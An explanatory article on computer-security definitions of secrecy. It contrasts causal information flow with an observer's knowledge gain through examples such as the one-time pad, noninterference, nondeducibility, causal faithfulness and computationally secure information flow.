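# When causal information flow and an observer's knowledge gain come apart

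## What are causal flow and knowledge gain, and when do they agree?

Causal flow and knowledge gain are two accounts of how a secret gets out. Causal flow occurs when the secret affects what an observer perceives. Knowledge gain occurs when the observer knows more about the secret after perceiving something than it did before. The two usually occur together. When someone reads a letter, for example, the words on the page determine what the reader sees, and the reader knows them afterwards. But computer security researchers have based separate definitions of secrecy on the two notions, and these definitions give different results whenever only one of the two occurs.

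Suppose a spy outside an embassy tapes a radio signal. The signal carries an order, either to stay or to leave, encrypted with a key that only the embassy and its ministry hold. If the order had been different, the tape would hold different sounds. But the tape fits both orders equally well, so the spy learns nothing about which one the ministry sent.

A detective wants to know whether a man who lives on an island slept in town on Tuesday. Nobody tells her, and he left no trace. She finds a log showing that the only bridge was shut from Tuesday morning until Wednesday noon, and concludes that he slept at home. She learned this from a log that his whereabouts did not affect. The log would read the same even if someone had unexpectedly flown him into town by helicopter.

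### Definitions for a secret of one bit

Let the secret S be a single bit, 0 or 1, whose value someone wants to keep from an observer. The observation O takes in everything the observer perceives, including the timing of events and the absence of a message. L collects all the other inputs that can bear on the observation: keys, weather, other people's actions, random noise. A rule f turns these into what the observer perceives:

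O = f(S, L)

Any randomness sits inside L, so the rule itself leaves nothing to chance.

There is *causal flow* from S to O if f(0, ℓ) ≠ f(1, ℓ) for some setting ℓ of the other inputs that can actually occur. This means that changing the secret while holding the other inputs at ℓ would change the observation. The definition doesn't depend on what anyone believes or on how often ℓ occurs. It is also broader than the everyday idea of a *message channel*, a route along which something is sent. If a burglar finds the windows of a house dark every evening, the owners have sent him nothing, but the lights would have been on if they had been at home.

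A stronger notion uses probabilities. Write do(S=s) for an *intervention*: someone sets S to s from outside, which cuts S off from its usual causes and leaves L with its ordinary distribution. The probability of an observation o under the intervention is then

P(O=o | do(S=s)) = the sum of P(L=ℓ) over all settings ℓ with f(s, ℓ) = o.

The secret has a *distributional effect* if this probability differs between s = 0 and s = 1 for some o. A distributional effect requires causal flow, because if f(0, ℓ) and f(1, ℓ) agree at every ℓ, the two sums contain the same terms. Causal flow can occur without a distributional effect, because differences at separate settings of L can cancel in the sum. *Masking* uses this cancellation by combining a secret with a hidden independent value, so that an observer learns nothing about the secret from the result alone.

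The bridge example shows how intervening differs from watching. Suppose the bridge is open nine nights in ten, and the man sleeps in town on half of the nights when it is open. An analyst who checks the nights he spent in town will find no closures, so P(closed | S=1) = 0. If she instead flew him into town by helicopter on random nights, one log in ten would show a closure, and the same would be true if she kept him at home on random nights. His whereabouts correlate with the log but don't affect it. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) makes the general point that measuring a causal effect requires perturbing the source. Without a perturbation, the analyst has only correlations, even if they look directional.

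Knowledge gain has a coarse version and a fine one. In the coarse version, an observer who sees o knows that the secret is in K(o), the set of all values s that can occur together with some ℓ for which f(s, ℓ) = o. The observer gains knowledge if K(o) leaves out a value that was possible before. If the secret is one bit, gaining knowledge means learning the secret exactly.

The fine version compares probabilities. An example in Halpern and O'Neill's *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (2018) shows why it is needed. Bob types a string drawn at random from a list of n, and the system sends it to Alice's screen. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray interferes and Alice sees a random string from the list instead. She can never rule out any string, so by the coarse test she gains nothing. But her probability that Bob typed the string she sees rises from 1/n to 1 − ε(n−1)/n. With two strings and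 a cosmic ray in one transmission out of fifty, it rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

From here on, knowledge gain includes any observation after which the posterior P(S=s | O=o) differs from the prior P(S=s), even if the observer ends up further from the truth. One time in a hundred, Alice will become 99 per cent sure of the wrong string, and the definition counts that as a gain too, although we wouldn't ordinarily call it knowledge.

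*Mutual information* condenses the comparison into one number. It is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; O) = the sum over s and o of P(s, o) · log₂ [ P(s, o) / (P(s) P(o)) ].

Knowledge gain is zero exactly when no possible observation would change the observer's probabilities. In the two-string version of Alice's case, it is about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. The formula contains no intervention and is symmetric in S and O, so it isn't enough on its own to distinguish the bridge log from a confession.

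### The causal tradition and the epistemic tradition

The causal notion entered computer security through Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, although Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, credits some prior work to Cohen and Feiertag. They considered a machine with many users, some cleared for secret material (later called "high" users) and some not ("low" users). *Noninterference* is the requirement that changing secret inputs never changes what the observer sees. Goguen and Meseguer test for it by deleting the high users' commands from a sequence and running the machine on both versions. For any sequence, a low user must get the same output each time. For instance, if a secret file did not exist at the start, the machine must keep reporting to the low user that there is no such file, whatever the high users have since written in it. Their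 introduction excludes breaches that arise by logical or statistical inference from information the observer was entitled to have, so the definition never covered the detective. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated the idea in causal terms, saying that information flows from one party to another exactly when the first party's actions change what the second perceives. Yet he also describes the low user's command and the resulting output as an experiment to learn about what happened earlier, so even in the causal tradition, interference mattered because an observer might learn something from it.

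*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proves that noninterference is a causal property in the scientist's sense, even for machines that may behave randomly. Its probabilistic version of noninterference requires that any two input sequences with the same low part produce the same probability distribution over low outputs. The paper translates the machine into a structural equation model, Judea Pearl's formalism, in which an equation computes each dependent variable from its causes and an intervention replaces that equation with a constant. In this model, a high input has an effect on the low outputs if two settings of it yield different distributions over them. The paper proves that a machine violates probabilistic noninterference if and only if, for some fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs.

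In the terms used here, probabilistic noninterference means that the secret has no distributional effect at any setting of the low inputs. The original 1982 definition involves no randomness, and when every input besides the secret counts as low, it means the absence of causal flow. This difference matters for the spy's tape. The coded signal passes the test if the modeller treats the key as a random choice inside the machine, because the key is then averaged over, but it fails if the modeller lists the key among the low inputs and fixes it.

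Tschantz and colleagues also prove that an analyst cannot establish interference with certainty if she can feed a system inputs and read its outputs but cannot open it up or reset it. A researcher who wants to know what Google does with a visitor's data is in roughly this position. Any record she collects could also have come from a system that emits the same outputs regardless of its inputs. Causal flow depends on what the system would have done given different inputs, which a single history cannot establish. They therefore propose randomised experiments, which test for interference statistically rather than with certainty.

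The epistemic tradition starts from the observer's state of information instead. David Sutherland's *nondeducibility* (1986) describes a system as a set of possible worlds, each of which determines what the high user and the low user see. No information flows between the two if every possible view of the low user is compatible with every possible view of the high user. Halpern and O'Neill extended the idea to agents who interact over time. An agent's local state contains all the information she has access to, and she knows a fact if it is true at every point, in every possible history, where her local state is the same. One agent maintains total secrecy towards another if the second can never rule out any state of the first. Halpern and O'Neill prove that this is equivalent to the second agent knowing no fact that depends only on the first agent's state, except facts that hold throughout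 the system. Total secrecy is nearly always too strong a requirement. Two agents who share a clock can each rule out every state of the other that belongs to a different time of day, so in practice one protects only part of the state or allows the observer to know the time. The probabilistic version, which requires the posterior to equal the prior, goes back to Claude Shannon's 1949 work on cryptography. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026) observes that most logical analyses still define secrecy in terms of knowledge and ignorance rather than treating it as a basic notion.

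In *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), McLean objected that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing, not of flow, because it is symmetric. If a low view excludes a high view, that high view also excludes the low one, so the definition cannot distinguish the direction of flow. He describes a system in which a low user types any number from a set, the machine shows it to a high user, and the high user must then type a different one. The low user now knows one number that the high user did not type. The system therefore violates nondeducibility, but McLean finds it intuitively secure because all the influence runs from low to high. Halpern and O'Neill partly answer the objection by pointing out that the symmetry holds for total secrecy but generally disappears once the requirement protects only part of an agent's state. Their reply does not resolve McLean's example, in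 which the low user knows something about the secret even though the secret did not cause that knowledge. The example shows that nondeducibility is not a definition of flow, but it does not show that nondeducibility gets knowledge wrong.

### Conditions under which the two coincide

Despite all this, there is a class of situations in which the causal question and the epistemic question have the same answer. Assume the following about the observer and the secret:

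- S is statistically independent of the other inputs L.
- The observer knows L.
- The observer knows the rule f and can reason without limit.
- The observer did not already know S, so both values have positive prior probability.
- O really does include everything the observer perceives, silence and timing among it.

Then, at any setting ℓ that can occur, the observer gains knowledge of S if and only if there is causal flow at ℓ.

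To prove this, suppose first that there is flow, so f(0, ℓ) ≠ f(1, ℓ). By independence, both values of the secret are still possible when L = ℓ. The observer knows f and ℓ, so it can work out what it would perceive under each value and rule out the one that doesn't match what it does perceive. It now knows S. Next suppose there is no flow, so f(0, ℓ) = f(1, ℓ). The observer would perceive the same thing under either value, so by Bayes' rule its probabilities stay at P(S=s | L=ℓ). By independence, these equal the prior P(S=s), so the observer has gained no knowledge of S.

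The argument also gives the amount. Write H(S) for the observer's prior uncertainty about the secret in bits. Under the five conditions,

I(S; O, L) = H(S) · P( f(0, L) ≠ f(1, L) ),

which is the prior uncertainty multiplied by the probability that the other inputs land on a setting where the secret matters. Imagine a warning light that comes on only if a fault is present (S = 1) and the sensor is powered (L = 1). If the fault is as likely as not, the sensor has power a quarter of the time, and the observer can see whether it does, she learns a quarter of a bit on average: everything when there is power, nothing when there is none.

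Halpern and O'Neill prove a related result for systems in which every agent makes an initial choice and chance or fixed rules determine what happens next. They say an observer obtains no evidence about the others' choices if, given its own choice, the probability of each possible observation is the same whatever the others chose. Because an initial choice has no causes inside the model, this means that the others' choices have no distributional effect on what the observer sees. Halpern and O'Neill show that this condition holds exactly when the others' choices stay secret in the probabilistic sense, provided that the observer either always knows the system's time or forgets nothing. Their result also requires the agents' choices to be independent. If the choices are correlated, an agent learns something about the others simply by making its own choice, and they exclude such situations by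 assumption.

Each condition rules out a particular kind of divergence. Without independence, an observer can gain knowledge without any causal flow. The detective does so because the closed bridge is a *common cause*, a third factor that affects both the man's whereabouts and the log.

When one of the other conditions on the observer fails, the opposite happens, and information flows without the observer gaining knowledge. The spy, for example, does not know the key, which belongs to L. Someone who has already read a letter learns nothing from hearing it read aloud, though every word of it affects what he hears. An observer who does not know the rule f can also fail to learn anything, and Tschantz and colleagues report a real instance from earlier research on web advertising. Researchers who posed as different visitors found that a profile presented as a gay man's drew many more advertisements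 for nursing schools. Sexual orientation therefore affects a school's list of people who respond to the advertisements, but the school can infer nothing about orientation from the list unless it knows about the pattern. (One could also treat the unknown rule as another hidden input, like the spy's key.) Limits on reasoning matter most for ordinary encryption, where an observer may have all the information needed to work out the secret but be unable to finish the calculation. For such observers, Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing knowledge with a notion of what the observer can compute.

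Unlike the other conditions, the condition on O applies to the analyst rather than the observer. Suppose a guard stays silent because nothing is wrong. The guard's employer notices the silence and draws the right conclusion, but an analyst who records only the messages that arrive will find no flow. This looks like knowledge without flow only because the analyst left the silence out of the list of observations. Goguen and Meseguer's output function covers whatever the system gives its users, but they acknowledge that users can presumably get information in other ways, which they do not try to describe. McLean's model closes part of this gap by including the computing resources that a user can detect the machine consuming, so a delay becomes part of what the low user sees.

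A one-bit secret is enough to produce all four combinations of flow and gain. In the table, S ⊕ L is 1 if S and L differ and 0 if they are the same.

| | Knowledge gain | No knowledge gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal flow** | O = S. The observer reads an open note. | O = S ⊕ L, where L is a fair coin toss hidden from the observer. The spy tapes the coded order. |
| **No causal flow** | O = L, where L is correlated with S. The detective reads the bridge log. | O = L, where L is independent of S. The observer reads a weather report from another country. |

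Noninterference in its original form, with L counted among the low inputs, forbids the cases in the top row of this table. Probabilistic secrecy forbids those in the left-hand column. McLean held that a true breach of security needs both a statistical and a causal dependency, so only the open note qualifies. Tschantz and colleagues point out that his formal model could identify causes only by their order in time. His criterion does not depend on that model, however.

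## How can a secret change what an observer sees and reveal nothing?

The spy's tape depended on the order without revealing it. The simplest cipher with this property is the *one-time pad*. The sender and the receiver share a string of random bits, the key, which is as long as the message, and they use it only once. For a one-bit message M and a one-bit key K, the sender transmits

C = M ⊕ K

where ⊕, called exclusive or (XOR), again marks whether the two bits differ. The receiver computes C ⊕ K, which gives back M. In the terms used so far, M is the secret, C is the observation and K is the only other input. If 0 means "stay" and 1 means "leave", there are four possibilities:

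| Message M | Key K | Transmission C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stay) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (stay) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (leave) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (leave) | 1 | 0 |

We can check for causal flow by comparing rows with the same key. Changing the message from 0 to 1 changes the transmission from 0 to 1 when K = 0, and from 1 to 0 when K = 1, so there is causal flow at every setting of the key.

Now let the key be a fair coin toss, independent of the message. If someone sets the message to 0, the transmission is 1 exactly when the key is 1. If someone sets it to 1, the transmission is 1 exactly when the key is 0. Therefore

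P(C=1 | do(M=0)) = P(K=1) = 1/2
P(C=1 | do(M=1)) = P(K=0) = 1/2

and the message has no distributional effect. A spy who thought the two orders equally likely, and who then records a 1, computes P(M=1 | C=1) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/2. A spy who started out 80 per cent sure of "leave" stays 80 per cent sure.

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called this absence of knowledge gain *perfect secrecy*. He allowed the enemy unlimited time and assumed that the enemy knows how the cipher works and how likely each key is. The secrecy depends entirely on the enemy not knowing which key was used. Shannon wrote that the "might have been" keys matter as much to the enemy as the actual one, and he compared them to threats in chess, which shape a game even though nobody carries them out. If the ministry had always used the same key and the spy knew it, the spy could have learned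 the order from the same tape.

Lecture notes from Boston University give two definitions of this kind of security. Under the first, seeing the transmission leaves the enemy's probabilities for the messages unchanged, whatever they were at the start. Under the second, any given transmission is equally likely whichever message is sent. Because the sender picks the key independently of the message, the second definition means that the message has no distributional effect. By Bayes' rule, the enemy's probability for a message M after seeing a transmission C is the old probability multiplied by P(C | M) / P(C), and this factor is always 1 exactly when P(C | M) is the same for every message. So with the one-time pad, there is no knowledge gain and no distributional effect, even though information flows causally from the message to the transmission.

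Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Every message must remain possible after an eavesdropper intercepts a transmission, so for each message there must be a key that turns it into that transmission. These keys must all be different, because if one key turned two messages into the same transmission, the receiver could not tell them apart. A sender who transmits continuously must therefore produce new key material at least as fast as new text.

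Like the spy's coded signal, the one-time pad passes the probabilistic noninterference test of Tschantz and colleagues if the key is a random choice inside the machine. In lecture slides from Purdue University, the key is instead an input. One high user writes the message, a second generates a random string as the key, and the low user receives the XOR of the two. According to the slides, this system satisfies nondeducibility but not noninterference. It fails the deletion test because deleting the message changes the low user's output wherever the message contains a 1.

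This verdict is reasonable if the aim is to protect the message and the key together. A low user who sees C = 1 can rule out two of the four combinations in the table, those where M and K are equal. The user therefore gains one bit of information about the pair, but none about M or K alone. Someone who only wants to hide the order can ignore that bit, but it becomes a problem if the ministry reuses the key.

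### How masking fails

Suppose the key is 0 with probability 0.9. Then the transmission is 1 with probability 0.1 if someone sets the message to 0, and with probability 0.9 if someone sets it to 1. The message now has a distributional effect, and a spy who began at even odds and records a 1 is 90 per cent sure of "leave". If M is uniform and the key is 0 with probability p, then

I(M; C) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂ (1−p)

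which is about 0.53 bits at p = 0.9. The spy still can't rule out either order, so the coarse test for knowledge gain detects nothing, just as it missed the leak in the cosmic-ray example. Perfect secrecy needs an exactly fair key, but small biases do little damage. At p = 0.6 the leak is about 0.03 bits, and at p = 0.51 it is about 0.0003.

Even a fair key fails if the sender sees it before choosing an input. Halpern and O'Neill discuss a machine, simplified from one by Wittbold and Johnson, that shows a high user a random bit y and then XORs it with the bit the user types next. The low user sees the result. Either result is possible whichever bit the high user types, so the machine passes a test that checks only whether the low user can rule out high inputs. But the high user can send a bit x by typing x ⊕ y, because the low user then sees x ⊕ y ⊕ y = x. The low user learns the message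 but nothing about what the high user typed. Halpern and O'Neill attribute the problem to a model in which only the typed inputs are protected. They fix it by requiring that the user's plan for choosing inputs also stay secret.

Using a key twice is a more familiar mistake. Suppose the ministry sends M₁ ⊕ K on Monday and M₂ ⊕ K on Tuesday. Neither tape reveals anything alone, but when the spy XORs them the key cancels:

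(M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

The spy now knows whether the two orders were the same. If the staff were still in the building on Monday night, Monday's order was presumably to stay, so the spy can work out Tuesday's.

With longer messages, the spy may not need a clue like this, because ordinary language is predictable. Shannon illustrates the effect of reusing a key with a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to one fixed table. A spy who has intercepted about 15 letters of English usually still has many plausible readings to choose from, but by about 50 letters there is usually only one.

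### When the key arrives later

Suppose the ministry used a fair key, and used it once. The spy records the transmission on Monday and finds the key in the embassy's rubbish on Friday. The key is a coin toss that the order did not affect, and anyone who found it without having the tape would learn nothing. But the spy has the tape, and reads the order on Friday. In bits, if the two orders were equally likely,

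I(M; C) = 0, I(M; K) = 0, I(M; C, K) = 1.

The information flowed on Monday, but the spy learned the message on Friday. Shannon observed that the intended receiver knows only one thing the enemy doesn't, the key. From Friday the spy has the key too, and can therefore read the message as well as the embassy can.

It is hard to say which of the two items revealed the order. The spy learned the order when the key turned up, but if the spy had found the key first and recorded the transmission afterwards, the knowledge would have come with the transmission. The order affected the transmission and not the key, but the ministry could have produced the same two bits the opposite way, by broadcasting a coin toss on Monday and then writing down the bit that gives the order when XORed with the first. Monday's broadcast would then have had nothing to do with the order.

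The spy could not tell these two procedures apart. Even an experimenter who could choose the order and read both bits would get the same results from each procedure: for either order, the two pairs of bits that fit it would each come up half the time. To find out which bit depended on the order, the experimenter would have to change one of the bits and see whether the other changed. It is therefore more accurate to say that the two bits together revealed the order and that neither did so alone. It also follows that nobody can judge whether Monday's recording was harmless from what the spy knew on Monday. (A cipher that a faster computer might one day break raises a similar problem.)

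### Effects that cancel and messages that repeat

A secret can also affect an observation in two ways that offset each other. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, describe an example from Hesslow. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can also cause clots. If the two effects balance, women who take the pill get clots exactly as often as women who don't.

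In a version with invented figures, clots occur in 3 out of 1,000 women on the pill, none of whom become pregnant. Among women not on the pill, clots occur in 1 out of 1,000 who are not pregnant and 21 out of 1,000 who are. If a tenth of the women not on the pill are pregnant, the overall rate in that group is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 out of 1,000. An employer who hears that a woman has had a clot therefore learns nothing about whether she takes the pill. There is still causal flow, because the pill causes clots in some women and prevents them in others.

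As with the one-time pad, extra information undoes the concealment. Suppose the employer thinks the woman is equally likely to take the pill or not, and then learns that she isn't pregnant. That alone raises the probability that she takes it to 53 per cent. Learning about the clot as well raises it to 77 per cent.

The cancellation can also be exact in every individual case. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which X affects Z both directly and through Y:

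Y = αX + ε₁
Z = βY − αβX + ε₂

The noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of X and of each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = βε₁ + ε₂, which does not contain X. Similarly, a household could hide a guest from anyone who reads its electricity meter by using a battery to supply exactly as much power as the guest uses, so that the meter shows the same reading whether or not the guest is there.

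By the definition used here, this is not causal flow, because changing the secret would not change the observation under any setting of the other inputs. Both causal routes are still real, and if someone disconnected the battery, the guest would show up on the meter. So the pill example has flow without knowledge gain, while in this one the battery prevents the flow.

More commonly, a message reveals nothing because it repeats what the observer already knows. Suppose a reliable cook tells the spy that the staff are staying, and the ministry then broadcasts the same order unencrypted. The order affects the broadcast, and setting the order from outside would change the broadcast's distribution, so this is a flow under both causal definitions. But the spy already assigned the order a probability of 1, and the broadcast doesn't change that. Shannon's example of redundancy is the letter *u* after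 *q* in English, which a writer could leave out without losing any information.

The broadcast would have provided one bit of information on its own, but it provides none after the cook's report. The late key does the opposite, providing nothing on its own but one bit to someone who has the tape. If the cook were right only 95 per cent of the time, the broadcast would still provide about 0.29 bits after the report.

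An observer's earlier knowledge can make a message useless for learning a secret without determining the secret itself. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) contains a set of equations that allows this. In the simplest case, X₁ is the secret, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, and X₃ is X₁ + X₂ plus more noise. In the paper, the secret and both noise terms are independent normal variables with the same variance. An observer who already knows X₃ learns nothing more about X₁ from X₂. A high value of X₂ suggests that X₁ is high, but it also accounts for more of the known X₃, which suggests that X₁ is low. With these coefficients, the two inferences cancel exactly.

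### Why these cases mislead causal discovery

Researchers in *causal discovery* try to work out from data which variables affect which. Many of their methods assume *faithfulness*, as *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) notes. Under this assumption, whenever two variables are independent in the data, possibly after taking some others into account, the structure of the causal graph explains why. *Shaking the causal tree* (2022) describes faithfulness as meaning that each direct cause has an observable effect, whatever one knows about the others.

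The one-time pad violates faithfulness because the message affects the transmission but does not correlate with it. The balanced pill and the battery also violate faithfulness. The cook's report does too, though less obviously, because the broadcast is independent of the order for anyone who has the report, even though the order causes it.

An algorithm that compared M, K and C two at a time would conclude that they were three unrelated coin tosses. Marx and colleagues show that an algorithm can find the connection by considering all three together, because any two become dependent given the third. It still could not identify which one was the XOR of the other two, for much the same reason that the spy could not tell which bit the order had affected. The pill's effect is harder to detect because the same pattern of correlations would appear if taking the pill and having a clot were independent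 causes of pregnancy.

*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) extends the XOR example to larger numbers of variables. If a sender XORs a message with ten fair and independent keys, an observer who has the transmission and nine of the keys still knows nothing about the message. An algorithm would have to examine all twelve variables at once to find the connection. (Transfer entropy, a numerical measure of information flow, also has trouble with XOR.)

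The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations are rare. Marx and colleagues cite a proof that violations have measure zero in two standard classes of model, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce one. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery* also grants that its own examples may be uncommon in nature. In practice, near-violations cause trouble too, and Marx and colleagues report that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples. For instance, if a key is 0 with probability 0.51, the correlation between message and transmission is only 0.02, which a thousand observations would not reliably distinguish from chance.

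The defence is also much weaker when someone has a reason to hide something. A fair key is unlikely to arise by accident, but cryptographers make fair keys on purpose. If an employee encrypted a company's files with a one-time pad before sending them out, an auditor looking for correlations between the files and the outgoing traffic would find none.

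## Does encryption that could in principle be broken count as a flow?

The one-time pad needs a key as long as the text, which makes it impractical for most purposes. Practical ciphers instead use a short key, often 128 or 256 bits, for messages of any length. Cryptographers call the original text the *plaintext* and the encrypted text the *ciphertext*. With a short key there are far more possible plaintexts than keys, so by Shannon's argument the secrecy can't be perfect. Most plaintexts don't fit a given ciphertext under any key, and a spy with unlimited time could rule them out.

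We can put a lower bound on how much the ciphertext gives such a spy. Anyone who has both the ciphertext C and the key K can compute the plaintext M. The spy's uncertainty about M after seeing C is therefore at most the uncertainty about K, which means that

I(M; C) ≥ H(M) − H(K).

If a random 1,000-bit plaintext is encrypted with a 128-bit key, the ciphertext contains at least 872 bits of information about the plaintext. If the plaintext is a page of ordinary language, usually only one key turns the ciphertext into anything readable, so the ciphertext determines the plaintext. But the obvious way to find that key, trying them all, would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys a second.

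Therefore only an ideal reasoner, not a real spy, gains knowledge from the tape. Haav and Laud, in *Typing Computationally Secure Information Flow in Jif*, accept that a ciphertext depends on the plaintext and that an attacker with unbounded resources could recover the plaintext. They still want to call a program secure if it publishes only ciphertexts, because no reasonable attacker can deduce anything from them. This requires a definition of secrecy that accounts for the observer's computing power.

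### Computational indistinguishability

Suppose the ministry encrypts one of two plaintexts of equal length, m₀ or m₁, and the spy runs a program A on the ciphertext. The program prints 1 or 0. It is useful to the spy only if it prints 1 noticeably more often for one plaintext than for the other. The two ciphertexts are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient program can manage this. In symbols, for every efficient A,

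| P( A(Cₙ(m₀)) = 1 ) − P( A(Cₙ(m₁)) = 1 ) | is negligible in n,

where Cₙ(m) is the ciphertext of m under a random key of n bits. "Efficient" means that A may toss coins but its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power.

If the plaintext had no effect on the ciphertext's distribution, the difference would be exactly zero for every A, however long A ran. The one-time pad meets that standard. With a short key, a program that tries every key can make the difference close to 1, but it needs about 2ⁿ steps, which isn't efficient. The definition allows a negligible difference because a spy may guess the key by luck.

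The definition has two weaknesses. It describes what happens as keys get longer, so the ministry can't use it to determine whether a 128-bit key is long enough against a particular enemy. And for practical ciphers, cryptographers rely on unproved assumptions that certain calculations are hard.

### Why publishing a ciphertext violates noninterference

Consider a program with one line:

```
l := encrypt(k, a)
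```

The key k and the plaintext a are secret, and anyone can read the ciphertext l. The receiver has to be able to decrypt l, so two different plaintexts can't produce the same ciphertext under the same key. Changing a while holding everything else fixed therefore changes l, so there is causal flow from a to l for every key. The same argument applies to any program that publishes a ciphertext of a secret. Treating the key as a random choice inside the machine removes the flow for the one-time pad, but not here, because with a short key the distribution of l still depends on a.

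Lund and Mödersheim point out in *Dolev-Yao Information Flow* that ordinary noninterference treats the ciphertext itself as secret, so a program may not send it over a public network, even though people usually encrypt data in order to send it that way. In *A Type System for Computationally Secure Information Flow*, a set of slides on joint work with Varmo Vene, Laud (2005) still calls these cases information flows but would permit them when exploiting them takes unreasonable resources.

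The common workaround is *declassification*, in which the programmer marks a value as fit for release. But *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) warns that a careless or dishonest programmer could use a mark intended for ciphertexts to release the plaintext. Other researchers changed the definition of security instead.

### Laud's definition for limited attackers

Laud (2001), in *Semantics and Program Analysis of Computationally Secure Information Flow*, objected that earlier definitions allowed the attacker to be any function, even one that no computer could calculate. In his version, a secret is *recoverable* if some efficient algorithm that reads the public outputs can guess the answer to some yes-or-no question about the secret with a more than negligible advantage over every efficient algorithm that guesses without them. A program is secure if its secret isn't recoverable.

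The one-line program passes if the cipher is good enough. Laud requires that no efficient attacker can distinguish between two cases. In the first, two black boxes encrypt whatever the attacker feeds them, each with its own key. In the second, the boxes discard the input and encrypt a string of zeros, both with the same key. Such a cipher hides the plaintext and whether two ciphertexts contain the same text or use the same key.

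Laud also gives a method for checking programs that records *sets* of variables from which an attacker might recover the secret, whereas older methods label each variable separately as secret or public. After the one-line program runs, his method lists two sets, one containing only the plaintext and the other containing the ciphertext and the key. The second set matches the example of the spy who needed both Monday's tape and Friday's key.

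But recoverability misses some knowledge gain. Suppose a program publishes the ministry's order correctly 70 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the spy starts out 80 per cent sure that the order is "leave". The spy's confidence in "leave" rises to 90 per cent if the program prints "leave" and falls to 63 per cent if it prints "stay". The spy bets on "leave" either way and wins as often as before, so the order isn't recoverable even though the spy's probabilities have changed.

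A later definition catches this case. In Laud (2007), in *On the computational soundness of cryptographically masked flows*, it takes the form of a guessing game:

1. A referee draws two independent sets of inputs for the program.
2. The referee runs the program on one of them, chosen by a coin toss.
3. The attacker receives the secrets from the first set together with the program's public outputs, and has to guess whether the two belong together.

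A program satisfies *computational noninterference* if no attacker with reasonable resources can tell noticeably better than chance whether a secret and an output belong together. The 70 per cent program fails this test because its output agrees with the secret in 70 per cent of cases when the two belong together and in about 57 per cent when they don't.

Despite its name, computational noninterference is a knowledge-based definition. The game tests whether secrets and outputs are correlated, regardless of which one affected the other. A program that only printed the bridge log would fail if the islander's whereabouts were among its secret inputs, because the log and the whereabouts are correlated before the program runs. Laud pointed out in 2001 that earlier work usually assumed independent inputs without saying so. Under that assumption, the program would pass.

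### Comparing sets of possible ciphertexts

*Cryptographically-Masked Flows* (Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld, 2008, revised from a 2006 paper) presents a way to check programs without laborious proofs about efficient algorithms and negligible probabilities. Many real ciphers begin each encryption by choosing a random value, the *initial vector*, so encrypting the same text twice with the same key gives two different ciphertexts. Askarov and colleagues drop the probabilities and keep only the set of all ciphertexts that could result.

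A program then has a set of possible public results for each value of the secret. It satisfies *possibilistic noninterference* if, for any two values of the secret, every possible result under one looks the same to the attacker as some possible result under the other.

Everything now depends on which ciphertexts count as counterparts. Since an attacker can't read any of them, one might treat them all as alike. Askarov and colleagues show why this goes wrong with a program in which h is a secret bit:

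```
l1 := encrypt(k, a)
if h then l2 := encrypt(k, a)
     else l2 := l1
```

Anyone can compare l1 with l2. If they are identical, the program made a copy and h is false; otherwise, h is true. The attacker learns h without decrypting anything, but a definition that treats all ciphertexts as alike would accept the program. Askarov and colleagues call this *occlusion*, because the allowance for encryption hides a separate leak.

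Their solution is to count two ciphertexts as counterparts only if they have the same length and the same initial vector. Suppose for simplicity that there are just two possible vectors, 1 and 2. The possible results are then as follows:

| Program | Under one value of the secret | Under the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a once | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Encrypt again or copy, depending on h | h false: (1, 1) or (2, 2) | h true: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) or (2, 2) |

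The first program passes, because each result has a counterpart. The second fails, because (1, 2) can occur only if h is true.

The plaintext still affects the ciphertext in the first program. The definition omits this effect and covers only the initial vector, which does not depend on the plaintext. This simplification is reasonable if the rest of the ciphertext is useless to the attacker, which depends on the cipher and how the program uses it.

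### When the simplification is safe

A test that compares only which results are possible ignores how likely they are, as does the coarse test in the cosmic-ray example. Laud gives the example of a program that tosses a coin to decide whether to publish a secret number from 1 to 100 or a random number from the same range. Every number is possible whatever the secret is, so the program passes the test, even though it publishes the secret at least half the time.

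Laud proved that possibilistic noninterference implies computational noninterference if the cipher and the program meet certain conditions. The cipher must hide the plaintext, its length and the identity of the key, even when the plaintext contains keys. The cipher must also make it infeasible for an attacker to produce a ciphertext that decrypts to a message the key's owner never encrypted.

The program may create ciphertexts only with the ordinary encryption operation. Otherwise it could read the initial vector r from one ciphertext and encrypt the same secret again with r + 1. The program would still pass the comparison of sets, because the pair (r, r + 1) doesn't depend on the secret. But in counter mode, a standard encryption method, the cipher uses its key to generate a stream of random-looking blocks, starting from the initial vector, and XORs them with the text. Adding one to the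 vector shifts the stream by one block, so an attacker who lines up the two ciphertexts can cancel the stream and obtain the XOR of each block of the secret with the next, much as the spy did when the ministry used its key twice.

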